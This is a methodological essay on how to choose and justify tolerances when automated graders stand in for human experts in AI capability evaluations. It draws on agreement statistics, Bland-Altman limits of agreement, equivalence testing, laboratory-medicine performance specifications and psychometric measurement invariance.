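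*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, breaks the grading of professional work into detailed criteria, such as whether a file contains a particular value. Three experts graded 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced the work. They agreed on 99.8% of criteria, and the automated grader agreed with them on 96.2%, with a kappa of 0.91. Singh and colleagues attribute the experts' high agreement to the objective criteria. Better grading instructions can evidently reduce disagreement among experts, so the yardstick depends on how evaluators write the grading form as well as on the task.

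Singh and colleagues also report that, judged against the experts' majority verdict, the automated grader wrongly passed 2.4% of criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, a bias of about one percentage point in the models' favor. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed. These rates come from the more heavily weighted criteria, in a sample chosen to balance passes and fails, and may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

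In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), graders looked for behavior such as flattery or claims to have feelings. An initial study of 90 responses suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly interchangeable with a human grader, because it agreed with people 86.7% of the time and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. A second study tested three automated graders on 20 new responses for each of nine kinds of behavior.

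| Benchmark | Between people | Between people and automated graders |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| MKA | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| EUDAIMONIA, all behavior | 86.7% | 82.2%, 79.4% and 71.7% |
| EUDAIMONIA, flattery | 90.0% | 70.0%, 65.0% and 65.0% |

On flattery, people agreed with each other 90% of the time, and all three automated graders fell at least 20 points short of that, which is not visible in the pooled figures. On artificially human speech, such as fake hesitations, two of the graders agreed with people 82.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other only 75% of the time. The human figures are rough, though. The 90% comes from 18 matches in 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. An evaluator who bases a tolerance on so few comparisons should treat it as uncertain.

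The result also depends on whether the evaluator compares the two columns by difference or by ratio. GDPval's gap of 5.1 points and MKA's of 3.6 look similar. But the automated grader's average disagreement with experts on GDPval was 34.3%, about 1.2 times the experts' disagreement with each other, while on MKA it was 3.8%, or 19 times theirs. Under a strictly proportional rule like the 10% margin, MKA's grader would be much further from acceptable than GDPval's, even though it matched the experts far more often.

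### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

The argument for the yardstick began with the claim that a grader cannot match experts more closely than they match each other. This is false, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose every answer deserves either a pass or a fail, and each expert independently gives the right verdict with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability:

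*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A perfect grader agrees with each expert with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the grader agrees with each expert 80% of the time, but the experts agree with each other 68% of the time. The grader's agreement rate is higher whenever *p* is between 0.5 and 1.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports the same pattern in simulations. Richie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the noisy verdicts of two simulated annotators. The annotators had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, but the classifier had an average kappa of about 0.35 with them, because training on many verdicts averaged out their noise. This advantage could disappear when the classifier lacked information that the annotators used. The paper also cites an earlier count of 20 real systems that had exceeded human agreement.

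In the arithmetic example, a grader that makes independent errors and agrees with each expert 68% of the time is right on 80% of answers. A grader that matches human agreement is therefore about as accurate as one expert, which may be good enough where the developer would have accepted one expert's verdict. A developer who would want a panel for an important decision has no reason to accept a grader that is only as accurate as one panel member.

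### Errors that human agreement hides

Even this more modest standard works only if the experts' mistakes are reasonably independent. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical verdicts, the optimal grader under their test always returns the experts' majority vote. They designed the test for cases where no independent right answer is available, so the experts' collective verdict has to stand in for one.

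Suppose three experts share a mistaken belief and wrongly fail the same 20 of 100 answers, but grade the rest correctly. A grader that graded all 100 correctly would score below each expert on those 20 answers and tie on the others. Its mean difference would be 0.20, so it would fail the test at ε = 0.2. A grader with the same mistaken belief would agree with the experts on every answer. Past verdicts can also be unreliable, since software maintainers have rejected code that their projects had already accepted.

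Low agreement among human annotators can make a grader look worse or better than it should. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, noisy annotators sometimes made a grader fail, because their inconsistency made it hard to establish whether the grader or a human fitted the group better. Weak annotators could also make a grader look good, and the team warns that researchers could choose them deliberately. They ask researchers to publish the human agreement figures and, where agreement is low, to use an ε below 0.1 and more items. These precautions make abuse easier to spot, but weak annotators are still a poor standard.

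A bad grader can also pass the test when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds on only 5 of 100 hard tasks, and all three experts identify the successes correctly. An automated grader that failed every answer without reading it would tie with each expert on 95 tasks and lose on five. Its mean difference would be 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so it would pass even at ε = 0.1, despite missing all the evidence of the capability.

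Something similar happened on SummEval, where people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral had the highest advantage probability on that dataset and also gave mostly top scores for consistency, but its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12 overall. Calderon and colleagues propose correcting for this by giving rare labels more weight, which an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would usually need to do.

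Like the agreement coefficients, the yardstick ignores the direction of disagreement. Suppose two human experts would have differed on 15 of the 100 answers in the invented example, as the automated and human graders did, and that one expert alone passed eight of those answers while the other alone passed seven. The automated grader then exactly meets the human standard of 85% agreement, even though its total differs from the human grader's by 9 points and the two experts' totals differ by only one.

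### Why experts get the largest tolerance

The suggested values of ε rise with the skill of the human graders, from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts. Calderon and colleagues justify this on the grounds that experts provide a more reliable comparison and that replacing an expert saves more money and effort. Neither reason concerns the harm a wrong verdict could do.

That omission is serious for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators are likely to need experts when the material is specialized and the stakes are high, as when a virologist judges whether a model's instructions would work. The rule of thumb would give such an evaluation the loosest tolerance. At ε = 0.2, a grader could pass while trailing each expert by about 10 percentage points in the 100-answer case above, or by almost 20 with a much larger sample.

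Calderon and colleagues present their suggested values only as defaults, which is a reasonable reply. They accept any ε the researcher can justify, and they list the consequences of annotation mistakes as one reason for choosing a particular value. They also allow a winning-rate threshold above 0.5 in high-stakes domains. A developer could, for example, set ε at 0.05 and require the grader to win against every expert.

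This answers the objection to the default of 0.2 but gives up much of the original view. Disagreement among experts lets a developer compare an automated grader with another person, but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow if the grader put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The developer needs to know that before choosing ε.

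## Deriving the tolerance from the decision it serves

Medical researchers have long had a way to account for consequences when choosing a tolerance. A hospital that plans to replace one blood-pressure monitor with another expects the readings to differ a little, and needs to know whether the difference could change a patient's treatment. Bland and Altman use statistics to estimate how far apart two methods are likely to be, but say that the people who use the readings must judge which differences are harmless. Ideally they do this before collecting any data, partly because it helps them choose a sample size.

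Bland and Altman reasoned that doctors could use either of the two peak-flow meters if the readings were unlikely to differ by more than about 10 litres per minute, because a difference that small would not affect a patient's care. If the readings could differ by 100 litres per minute, the new meter would probably be unsatisfactory.

This approach covers more of the comparisons an AI evaluator needs to make than agreement coefficients do. It needs only two scores on the same scale for each model, so it can compare a lightweight test with a heavily elicited run as well as one grader with another. It doesn't apply to the gap between a model and a human baseline, because that gap is what the evaluator wants to measure, not measurement error.

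### Limits of agreement

Suppose an evaluator scores *n* models by two methods. With a bias of *d̄* and a standard deviation of *s* for the differences, the limits of agreement are:

*d̄* − 1.96*s* and *d̄* + 1.96*s*

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them will lie between the limits. The scores themselves don't have to be normally distributed. If both limits fall within the range of harmless differences, the evaluator can use either method.

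Another sample of models would give somewhat different limits, so Bland and Altman also provide approximate standard errors:

- for the bias, *s*/√*n*
- for each limit, √(3*s*²/*n*)

The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is the standard error multiplied by the appropriate value of the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The peak-flow meters had limits of agreement of about −80 and 76 litres per minute. With only 17 people, the confidence interval for the upper limit ran from 41 to 110. Even on the most optimistic reading, the differences were too large for clinical use.

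Bland and Altman contrast this with two devices that measure oxygen in the blood. The new device read 0.42 percentage points lower on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70, so the bias was probably real. But the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 points, which they judged small enough for the new device to replace the old one.

### A worked case with ten models

In another invented example, an automated grader and human experts both scored ten past models. The grader's scores minus the experts' scores are −1, 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 percentage points. The bias is 6 points and the standard deviation is 5, so the limits of agreement are 6 ± 9.8, or −3.8 and 15.8.

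The standard error of each limit is √(3 × 25/10), or 2.7 points. With nine degrees of freedom the *t* value is 2.26, so each limit is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The true upper limit could plausibly be from 9.6 to 22 points.

If the evaluator had decided beforehand that differences of up to 10 points were harmless, the grader would fail because its upper limit is 15.8. Two of the ten models already differ by more than 10 points, and with this bias and scatter, about 21% of similar models would. The confidence interval for that limit extends slightly below 10, so the grader could still be adequate, but that possibility is a poor reason to rely on it. Reducing the uncertainty in each limit to 2 points would take about 75 models.

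Limits of agreement also show the direction of the error, which kappa and alpha do not, so the tolerance can be stricter in one direction than the other. A developer who worries more about missing a dangerous model than about a false alarm might accept scores up to 16 points too high but only 2 points too low. This grader would meet the upper tolerance but fail the lower one.

### Trends and repeated runs

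The calculation assumes that the bias and scatter are roughly the same for weak and strong models. To check this, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of the two scores. Plotting it against either score alone would be misleading, because the difference is calculated from that score and so tends to correlate with it.

Suppose the ten differences above are in order from the weakest model to the strongest. The grader's scores are then almost exactly right for the weakest models and 14 points too high for the strongest. The average bias of 6 points describes neither group, and the grader will probably overestimate the next, stronger model by even more.

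When differences grow in proportion to the measurements, Bland and Altman take logarithms first, which turns the limits into ratios. In a comparison of two ways to measure how fast heart muscle shortens, about 95% of readings by one method were between 0.80 and 1.27 times the reading by the other.

Repeat measurements by the same method must also agree. When Bland and Altman measured the same people twice with each of two meters, they expected 95% of the repeat readings to differ by less than 56 litres per minute for the small meter and 43 for the large one. Even a perfect new method can't agree closely with an old one that varies this much. An evaluator who finds a large gap between a lightweight test and a full evaluation should therefore run each twice before deciding that the methods differ.

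Repeated runs need careful handling, however. Five runs on each of ten models produce 50 pairs of scores, but they are not 50 independent pairs, because runs of the same model resemble each other. Bland and Altman (2007), in *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual*, separate the variance of the differences into a part between subjects, σ_b², and a part within each subject, σ_w². For a single pair of measurements:

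*s*² = σ_b² + σ_w²

The paper's example has 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients. Treating the pairs as if they came from 60 patients made the limits slightly too narrow, but the difference disappeared after rounding to one decimal place. The error grows with the number of pairs per patient, and the paper cites a study that took 2,390 observations from seven patients. It also corrects its authors' 1999 account of the method, which multiplied by a quantity instead of dividing by it.

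The right limits depend on how many pairs of runs the evaluator will average for each future verdict. If σ_b² is 5 and σ_w² is 20, the difference between a single pair of runs has a variance of 25, and the limits are 9.8 points either side of the bias. Averaging five pairs reduces the variance to 5 + 20/5, or 9, and the limits to 5.9 points either side. The evaluator can use the narrower limits only if future verdicts also average five pairs.

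Different kinds of task can add further variation. Parker, Weir and colleagues (2016) faced a similar problem in *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement*, where 21 patients with lung disease wore five breathing monitors during up to eleven activities, such as sitting, sweeping and climbing stairs. They treated the patients as a random sample from a wider population and adjusted for the activity. Even the monitor with the narrowest limits of agreement had a range of −8.6 to 4.3 breaths per minute. An AI evaluator could use the same design, with models in place of patients and kinds of task in place of activities.

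### Testing for equivalence

A test that finds no significant difference between two methods does not show that they agree, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. If the evaluator had only three models, with the same bias of 6 points and the same standard deviation of 5, the usual *t* test would give a non-significant p-value of 0.17. But the 95% confidence interval for the bias would run from about −6 to 18 points. The test would find no significant difference because it had so little data, and an evaluator who relied on it could make almost any grader appear to agree by testing fewer models.

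Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses an equivalence margin, Δ, in advance and starts from the assumption that the bias is at least that large. Two one-sided tests then try to reject this assumption in each direction:

*t*₁ = (*d̄* + Δ)/(*s*/√*n*) and *t*₂ = (*d̄* − Δ)/(*s*/√*n*)

A sufficiently high *t*₁ rules out a bias of −Δ or lower, and a sufficiently low *t*₂ rules out a bias of Δ or higher. The methods count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, usually at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the bias to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. The Alternative Annotator Test uses one half of this procedure, since it tests only whether a grader is worse than an expert by less than ε.

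With ten models and a margin of 10 points, *t*₁ is 10.1 and *t*₂ is −2.5. The automated grader passes because *t*₁ is above the critical value of 1.83 and *t*₂ is below −1.83, although it failed when the evaluator compared its limits of agreement with the same 10 points.

| What the evaluator asks | Result for the ten models | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bias? | 95% interval for the bias: 2.4 to 9.6 | Yes |
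| Is the bias smaller than 10 points? | 90% interval for the bias: 3.1 to 8.9 | Yes |
| Will about 95% of models differ by less than 10 points? | Limits of agreement: −3.8 to 15.8 | No |

These answers are consistent because the equivalence test concerns the average over many models, while the limits concern individual models. A regulator checking whether a grader inflates scores across the industry could use the equivalence test. A developer deciding whether one new model has crossed a threshold needs the limits.

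An evaluator with only one model can still apply an equivalence test to the tasks, treating them as a sample from a larger pool. In the original invented example, the 9-point gap between the automated and human graders has a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 90% confidence interval from 2.7 to 15.3. The gap is within a simple tolerance of 10 points but fails an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. If the gap stayed at 9 points, the developer would need about 3,800 tasks to pass the test, so improving the grader would probably be easier.

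### The Milan hierarchy

Both procedures require a tolerance but don't supply one. Laboratory scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and in November 2014 they met in Milan to revise a hierarchy that an earlier conference in Stockholm had agreed. Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015), in *Defining analytical performance specifications*, published the resulting consensus statement. It gives three possible bases for deciding how accurate a test must be:

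1. the effect of the test's accuracy on patients' outcomes
2. biological variation in the substance it measures
3. the state of the art, meaning the best accuracy that laboratories can technically achieve

The best basis can vary from one substance to another, and one substance can have several tolerances for different uses.

According to the review *Internal quality control*, patient outcomes are the ideal basis for a tolerance, but a measurement error is hard to link directly to a patient's care. Laboratories therefore use biological variation more often. They use the state of the art in measurement when they lack data on variation or when the body doesn't regulate the substance closely.

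A direct outcome study for a dangerous capability would have to measure how much more harm results when evaluators misjudge a model by a given number of points. Nobody could ethically run that experiment, and safer substitutes also produce weak evidence. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, had only nine successes among 153 novices.

An evaluator can, however, calculate how often measurement error would change a verdict. Suppose models' true scores are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the threshold is 50%, and a grader has the same bias (6 points) and standard deviation (5 points) as in the ten-model case. The grader would wrongly put about 16% of the models above the threshold and fewer than 1% below it. With a bias of −6 points, these figures would swap, and the developer would miss about one model in six. A developer could choose acceptable rates of false alarms and misses,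 then work backwards to a tolerance. This is probably the closest an evaluator can now get to the outcome tier, although it counts wrong verdicts and not the harm they cause.

**Biological variation** has two parts, which Fraser (2020), in *Biological variation*, describes as fluctuation around one person's normal level and differences between people's normal levels. If CV_I is the variation within a person and CV_G the variation between people, a common rule in laboratories is:

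- scatter of the test ≤ 0.5 × CV_I
- bias of the test ≤ 0.25 × √(CV_I² + CV_G²)

Scatter equal to half the within-person variation, the maximum allowed, increases the total variation in a person's results by only about 12%, because √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12.

In AI, the equivalent of within-person variation might be the variation between runs of one model, and the equivalent of between-person variation might be the variation between models. If these had standard deviations of 4 and 12 points, the rule would allow scatter of up to 2 points and bias of up to 3.2 points. The grader in the ten-model case would exceed both limits.

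The analogy is weak, though. Physiology determines how much a person's blood chemistry fluctuates, but an evaluator can adjust a model's settings to change how much its answers vary. Making the model nearly deterministic would push the permitted scatter towards zero without changing how dangerous the model is. The variation between models also depends on which ones the evaluator includes. Even in medicine, the review *Analytical Sigma metrics* warns, newer estimates of biological variation may lead to goals so strict that no test on the market can meet them.

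**The state of the art** would be the easiest basis to apply to AI. An evaluator could look up the best agreement any automated grader has achieved on similar material and require a new grader to match it. But like disagreement among experts, this shows what level of agreement is achievable, not what level is safe. The tolerance would also be loosest in fields where nobody has built a good grader.

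*Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine*, a follow-up to the conference, allows minimum, desirable and optimum levels of accuracy. It also says that anyone who proposes a specification should state the reason for it, the source and quality of the evidence, and the intended use. AI developers could adopt this practice now, even though they can't yet supply the evidence for the outcome tier. If a developer publishes a 10-point tolerance with its reasons, outsiders can dispute those reasons.

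### Two medical tolerances

Two recent medical studies show how much depends on where the tolerance comes from. *Updated 2022 ACC/AHA Guideline Improves Concordance Between TTE and CT* (Kolck, Trippel and colleagues, 2024) compared ultrasound with CT in 137 patients who had Marfan syndrome or a related disorder. These conditions can enlarge the aorta, the body's main artery, until it tears. Guidelines recommend that doctors consider surgery when a patient with Marfan syndrome has risk factors such as aortic growth of 3 millimetres or more in a year. Kolck and colleagues therefore decided beforehand that the two kinds of scan should differ by no more than 2 millimetres.

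They tested two sets of rules for where on the vessel wall to measure. Under the 2010 rules, 49% of the paired readings at the aortic sinus, the part nearest the heart, differed by more than 2 millimetres. The 2022 rules reduced this to 26%. In the ascending aorta, the share fell from 41% to 29%.

The figures for the aortic sinus show why agreement didn't improve further. The new rules removed most of the bias, reducing the average difference from 2.66 millimetres to 0.30, but the standard deviation hardly changed, from 2.06 to 2.05. A researcher who looked only at the average might have called the two scans interchangeable, yet one patient in four still had a difference large enough to affect a decision about surgery. Setting a 2-millimetre tolerance based on 3 millimetres of growth is itself a judgment, but readers can see where it came from and dispute it.

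In *Acceptability Limits for Inter-instrument Variability in Viral Serological Tests*, Thirunavukkarasu, Suligavi and colleagues (2026) compared two machines that test blood for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C, using 830 samples. They write that acceptable limits should come before the data, but they could find none for these tests, so they derived one from their own results. Between 3% and 4% of the paired results fell outside the limits of agreement. Resampling the data 1,000 times gave upper estimates of 4% to 5%, and they proposed 5% as the acceptable level.

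This reasoning is circular. Limits of agreement calculated from a set of differences will contain about 95% of those differences in most datasets, however large the differences are. If the differences between the machines doubled, the limits would also double, and the share outside them would stay the same. The results are consistent with this. The machines' readings were less correlated for HIV (0.64) than for either kind of hepatitis (about 0.85), but nearly the same share of pairs fell outside the limits for all three.

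The proposed 5% is also a proportion of samples, so it doesn't limit how far apart two readings may be. The study used only samples that had tested negative, which provide little evidence about readings near the cutoff, where a small error could change a diagnosis. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out positive samples and that other laboratories need to confirm the 5% limit.

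An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by setting the tolerance to the range of differences it has measured between its automated grader and human graders on past models, a standard almost any grader would meet.

### Language-model graders

Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) applied these methods to automated grading in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*. ChatGPT and two instructors marked 930 written answers from three university courses on a scale from 0 to 15. Compared with the average of the instructors' marks, ChatGPT's marks had a bias of only −0.10 points, but the limits of agreement were −4.25 and 4.05 points.

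Kim and colleagues consider a university that accepts grading differences of up to 1.5 points. As a grader, ChatGPT would clearly fail that tolerance. But its intraclass correlation with the instructors' average was 0.76, which is "good" by Koo and Li's bands, so a fixed cutoff for the correlation could accept it.

The instructors would also fail to meet the tolerance, since the limits of agreement between their marks were −3.93 and 2.63. On the decision-based view, a difference that would give a student the wrong grade is just as harmful even if two instructors often differ by as much, so the university should keep the tolerance and have several people mark the answers that matter most. An evaluator who based the tolerance on human disagreement might relax it instead.

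The average bias hid two patterns. ChatGPT tended to be harsher than the instructors on weak answers and more generous on strong ones, a kind of trend that Bland and Altman's plot can reveal. Its marks were also 0.44 points too high in the prompt engineering course, 0.50 too low in Photoshop design and 0.59 too low in video production. These errors nearly cancelled when Kim and colleagues combined the courses.

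Disagreement was also more common near a pass mark. In a held-out set of answers, ChatGPT's mark and the instructors' average mark fell on the same side of a 12-point cutoff 68% of the time, but only 61% for answers within 1.5 points of it. Adjusting ChatGPT's marks separately for each course raised these figures to 76% and 69%. It also narrowed the limits of agreement to −3.16 and 3.33, which are still more than twice the 1.5-point tolerance.

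These limits describe marks for single answers, while a capability score combines many. If errors on different answers were independent, averaging 100 answers would reduce the scatter to a tenth, from about 2.1 points to 0.2. A grader that is too erratic to mark one student could therefore be adequate for an average. Averaging would not remove the bias within a subject, which in these courses was equivalent to 3 or 4 points on a 100-point scale.

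In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026) describe how two people and a language model graded 118 conversations with a chatbot at Westminster City Council in London. The chatbot answers questions from the council's website. The graders assessed seven aspects, including relevance, toxicity and whether the chatbot refused a request.

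On six of the seven, Knights and colleagues found no significant difference between the human and automated grades. Because this didn't establish agreement, they also calculated Bayes factors, dividing the probability of the data if the graders don't differ by the probability if they do. The values ranged from 3.8 to 14.1, which favoured no difference. The exception was conciseness, where the odds of a higher rating from the automated grader were only about a sixth of the odds for the human graders. This changed the verdict, because the human ratings put the chatbot's conciseness close to the council's 80% standard, while the automated ratings put it significantly below.

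Bayes factors can distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence, which ordinary significance tests cannot do. When Knights and colleagues compared the chatbot's safety with a 95% standard, the factors ranged from 0.51 to 1.97. Values this close to 1 meant that 118 conversations were too few to tell whether the chatbot's safety differed from the standard. The automated grader then assessed all 865 conversations and found no harmful chatbot messages in 98.6% of them, which is above the standard.

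A researcher can calculate a Bayes factor comparing no difference with some difference without deciding how large a difference would be harmful. The result also depends on how large the researcher assumes a difference is likely to be. If the researcher expects any difference to be large, data showing a small but important one can appear to support no difference. Equivalence testing requires the researcher to first set a margin for how large a difference is acceptable.

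The safety result also rests on too few harmful messages. If 1.4% of conversations contain one, a sample of 118 would have only one or two, which is too few to show whether the automated grader recognises the failures that people would. The council most needs to know this before leaving the grading to a machine.

### How well the approach fits AI capability scores

Scores on a capability test can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits how far two methods can disagree at either end. If human graders give a model 97%, an automated grader can exceed them by at most 3 points. Including very weak models therefore makes a grader look better. If the evaluator in the ten-model case added 30 old models that both methods scored at 0%, the upper limit of agreement would fall from 15.8 to 8.5 points, and the grader would meet the 10-point tolerance without having improved.

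Comparing the methods only on models that score fairly close to the threshold is a better remedy for this problem than transforming the scores. Logarithms don't solve it, because zero has no logarithm and the ceiling at 100% remains. Other transformations can handle percentages better, but Bland and Altman advise against them because the resulting limits are hard to interpret.

A medical researcher can recruit more patients, but few AI models are near the frontier at any one time, and human experts may have graded only some of them. Models from the same developer may also share training data and writing habits, so ten models could provide much less information than ten unrelated patients.

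Limits of agreement also apply only to future cases that resemble the sample, as Bland and Altman state in their 2007 paper. Dangerous-capability evaluations usually concern a new model that is stronger than its predecessors. It may write more persuasive wrong answers, or find correct solutions that an older grader doesn't recognise. The evaluator should therefore have people grade at least some of the new model's work before applying limits derived from earlier models.

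The hardest problem is relating score points to harm. Kolck and colleagues could start from a rate of growth at which doctors consider surgery. AI developers have no such figure, because nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its score rises from 49% to 58%. An evaluator can still ask whether a difference between two methods would change the verdict, but the answer depends on how close the model's score is to the threshold.

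A single tolerance therefore can't suit every model. The developer could instead tie the tolerance to its decision by committing to a rule in advance. For example, it could require human grading whenever the limits of agreement around an automated score include the threshold, or add a guard band, which is a safety margin beside the threshold. Comparing two measurement methods can't establish whether the threshold itself marks the point where serious harm becomes likely.

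## Checking first that the methods measure the same thing

Limits of agreement are useful only if both scores measure the same ability in the same units. Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, has methods for checking this. By psychometric standards, a 5-point tolerance is meaningful only if the evaluator has shown that 5 points represent the same difference in ability under both methods.

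Test designers choose and calibrate the questions in a human test by trying them on people, so a language model's score may not reflect the ability that the same score reflects in a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

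The argument is weaker when the test is the dangerous task itself. A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether or not it has the trait that makes a person good at hacking. But evaluators often infer one ability from another. For example, McCaslin and colleagues infer a lack of expert skill from a low score on a troubleshooting test, which assumes that the score and the skill are correlated in models as they are in people.

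The psychometric check also applies to the comparison between a model and a human baseline, which limits of agreement can't handle.

### The factor model and four levels of invariance

Psychometricians often describe the score on item *i* with a factor model:

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

Here *ξ* is the test-taker's ability, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept, *αᵢ*, is the expected score at an ability of zero. The loading, *λᵢ*, is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and *εᵢ* is random error. Sühr and colleagues use Meredith's (1993) definition of measurement invariance, which is that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. The groups can be humans and models, or the same set of models scored by two methods.

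Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, each stricter than the last. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of strain at work, explains the first three, and *Evidence of internal structure of the transactional eHealth literacy among Vietnamese youth* adds the fourth.

| Level | What must be equal | What an evaluator may then compare |
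|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which ability | Only whether the same abilities appear in both groups |
| Metric | Loadings as well | How ability relates to other things, and how much it has grown |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average ability |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Single scores, with the same margin of error |

Suppose a person with ability *ξ* scores 10 + 8*ξ* percent on a test, while a language model with the same ability scores 19 + 8*ξ* percent because the multiple-choice format suits models. At an ability of 5, the person would score 50% and the model 59%. Metric invariance holds because one more unit of ability adds 8 points for both, so a developer could still measure how much the model had improved since last year. Scalar invariance fails because the same ability gives different scores, and comparisons between the model and humans are off by 9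 points. If the capability threshold were the human experts' score of 50%, the model would reach it at an ability of about 3.9 instead of 5.

With unequal loadings, by contrast, the gap between equally able test-takers changes with their ability. If the model's scores were 10 + 10*ξ*, the gap would be 2 points at an ability of 1 and 10 points at an ability of 5, so no single tolerance would suit both.

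Strict invariance matters when an evaluator relies on one run. Two test-takers may both have an expected score of 50%, but if their errors have standard deviations of 3 and 9 points, the first will score above 55% about 5% of the time and the second about 29%.

When two graders mark the same answers, the ability behind those answers is the same, so a difference in intercepts is an ordinary bias. Humans and models produce different answers, so the evaluator has to use the pattern across items to separate ability from intercept. If a test favours models by the same amount on every item, the evaluator can't distinguish that advantage from greater ability, because both produce the same pattern.

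### Fit indices and the 0.01 rule

To test for invariance, researchers fit the factor model to both groups at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then with equal loadings, and then with equal intercepts too. Each restriction either worsens the fit or leaves it unchanged. If the fit gets much worse, the groups probably differ in the loadings or intercepts that were just made equal.

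Some tests don't measure the same thing in language models as they do in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes how Dorner and colleagues gave a human personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. Yet the usual coefficient of internal consistency was sometimes acceptable, so a researcher who checked only that would have missed the failure.

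In less obvious cases, someone has to decide how much worse is too much. A chi-squared test flags trivial differences when the sample is large. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) therefore simulated 20 other measures of fit for two groups and recommended three of them, including the change in the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_B − df_B)

The chi-squared statistic χ² measures misfit, and df is the number of degrees of freedom. *M* is the model under test, and *B* is a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. Suppose χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom by 2,000 for the baseline model, by 80 for the model with equal loadings, and by 96 for the model with equal loadings and intercepts. Making the intercepts equal then lowers the CFI from 0.960 to 0.952. Cheung and Rensvold's widely used rule allows a fall of up to 0.01, so these data would pass.

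Chen (2007) added cutoffs for other indices. *Measurement invariance of the satisfaction with leisure satisfaction scale* lists them for samples above 300 as 0.010 for CFI, 0.015 for the root mean square error of approximation and 0.030 for the standardized root mean square residual. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses a stricter cutoff of 0.010 for the standardized root mean square residual when testing intercepts, and reports that researchers don't agree on the best indices or cutoffs.

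The 0.01 rule may be too lenient. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data they knew were not invariant and found that a CFI cutoff of 0.002 generally performed well. The data in the example above would fail that cutoff.

Researchers also accept results that break the rule. In *The Italian language postpartum specific anxiety scale*, a validation study of a questionnaire for new mothers, the CFI fell by 0.02 when the researchers made the loadings equal. They described this drop as "just above" the threshold, though it was twice as large, and accepted metric invariance because two other indices had passed.

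These cutoffs are tolerances too, so the psychometric view still requires choosing a number, but at an earlier stage. Like the conventional cutoffs for kappa, the 0.01 rule isn't based on the harm a wrong verdict could do. A change in CFI also isn't in score points, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether the unequal intercepts shift scores by 1 point or 9. It is more useful to calculate the expected scores of equally able test-takers in each group and compare the gap with the largest harmless difference.

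Few tests are perfectly invariant, but researchers can relax the requirement in two ways. Under partial invariance, they let the parameters of a few items differ and use the remaining items to put both groups on one scale. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied this to mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and showed that items which work differently in two groups need not prevent a comparison. Under approximate invariance, researchers let every loading and intercept differ slightly, for instance by assuming that the differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. This is often more realistic than exact equality, but it requires researchers to set another tolerance, the size of that standard deviation.

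### Differential item functioning

Researchers can also examine one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Researchers usually estimate ability with the rest score, the number of other items a test-taker answered correctly.

In the Mantel-Haenszel method, researchers sort test-takers into bands of similar rest scores and compare the odds of success within each band. Suppose 60% of humans and 75% of models in a band answer an item correctly. The humans' odds are 1.5 and the models' odds are 3, which is twice as high. Under guidelines from ETS, the American testing organisation, DIF is negligible if one group's odds are less than 1.5 times the other's, moderate from 1.5 up to 2 times, and large at 2 times or more.

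Logistic regression can also detect an advantage that changes with ability:

logit *P*(correct) = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃(*R* × *G*)

*R* is the rest score, and *G* is 0 for humans and 1 for models. A non-zero β₂ resembles a difference in intercepts, and a non-zero β₃ resembles a difference in loadings.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a chemistry test (22 items, 931 students) and to the quantitative part of a university entrance exam (40 items, more than 4,800 applicants). Six chatbots took each test 20 times. Logistic regression flagged ten items on each test at a cutoff of 0.035 for the improvement in fit.

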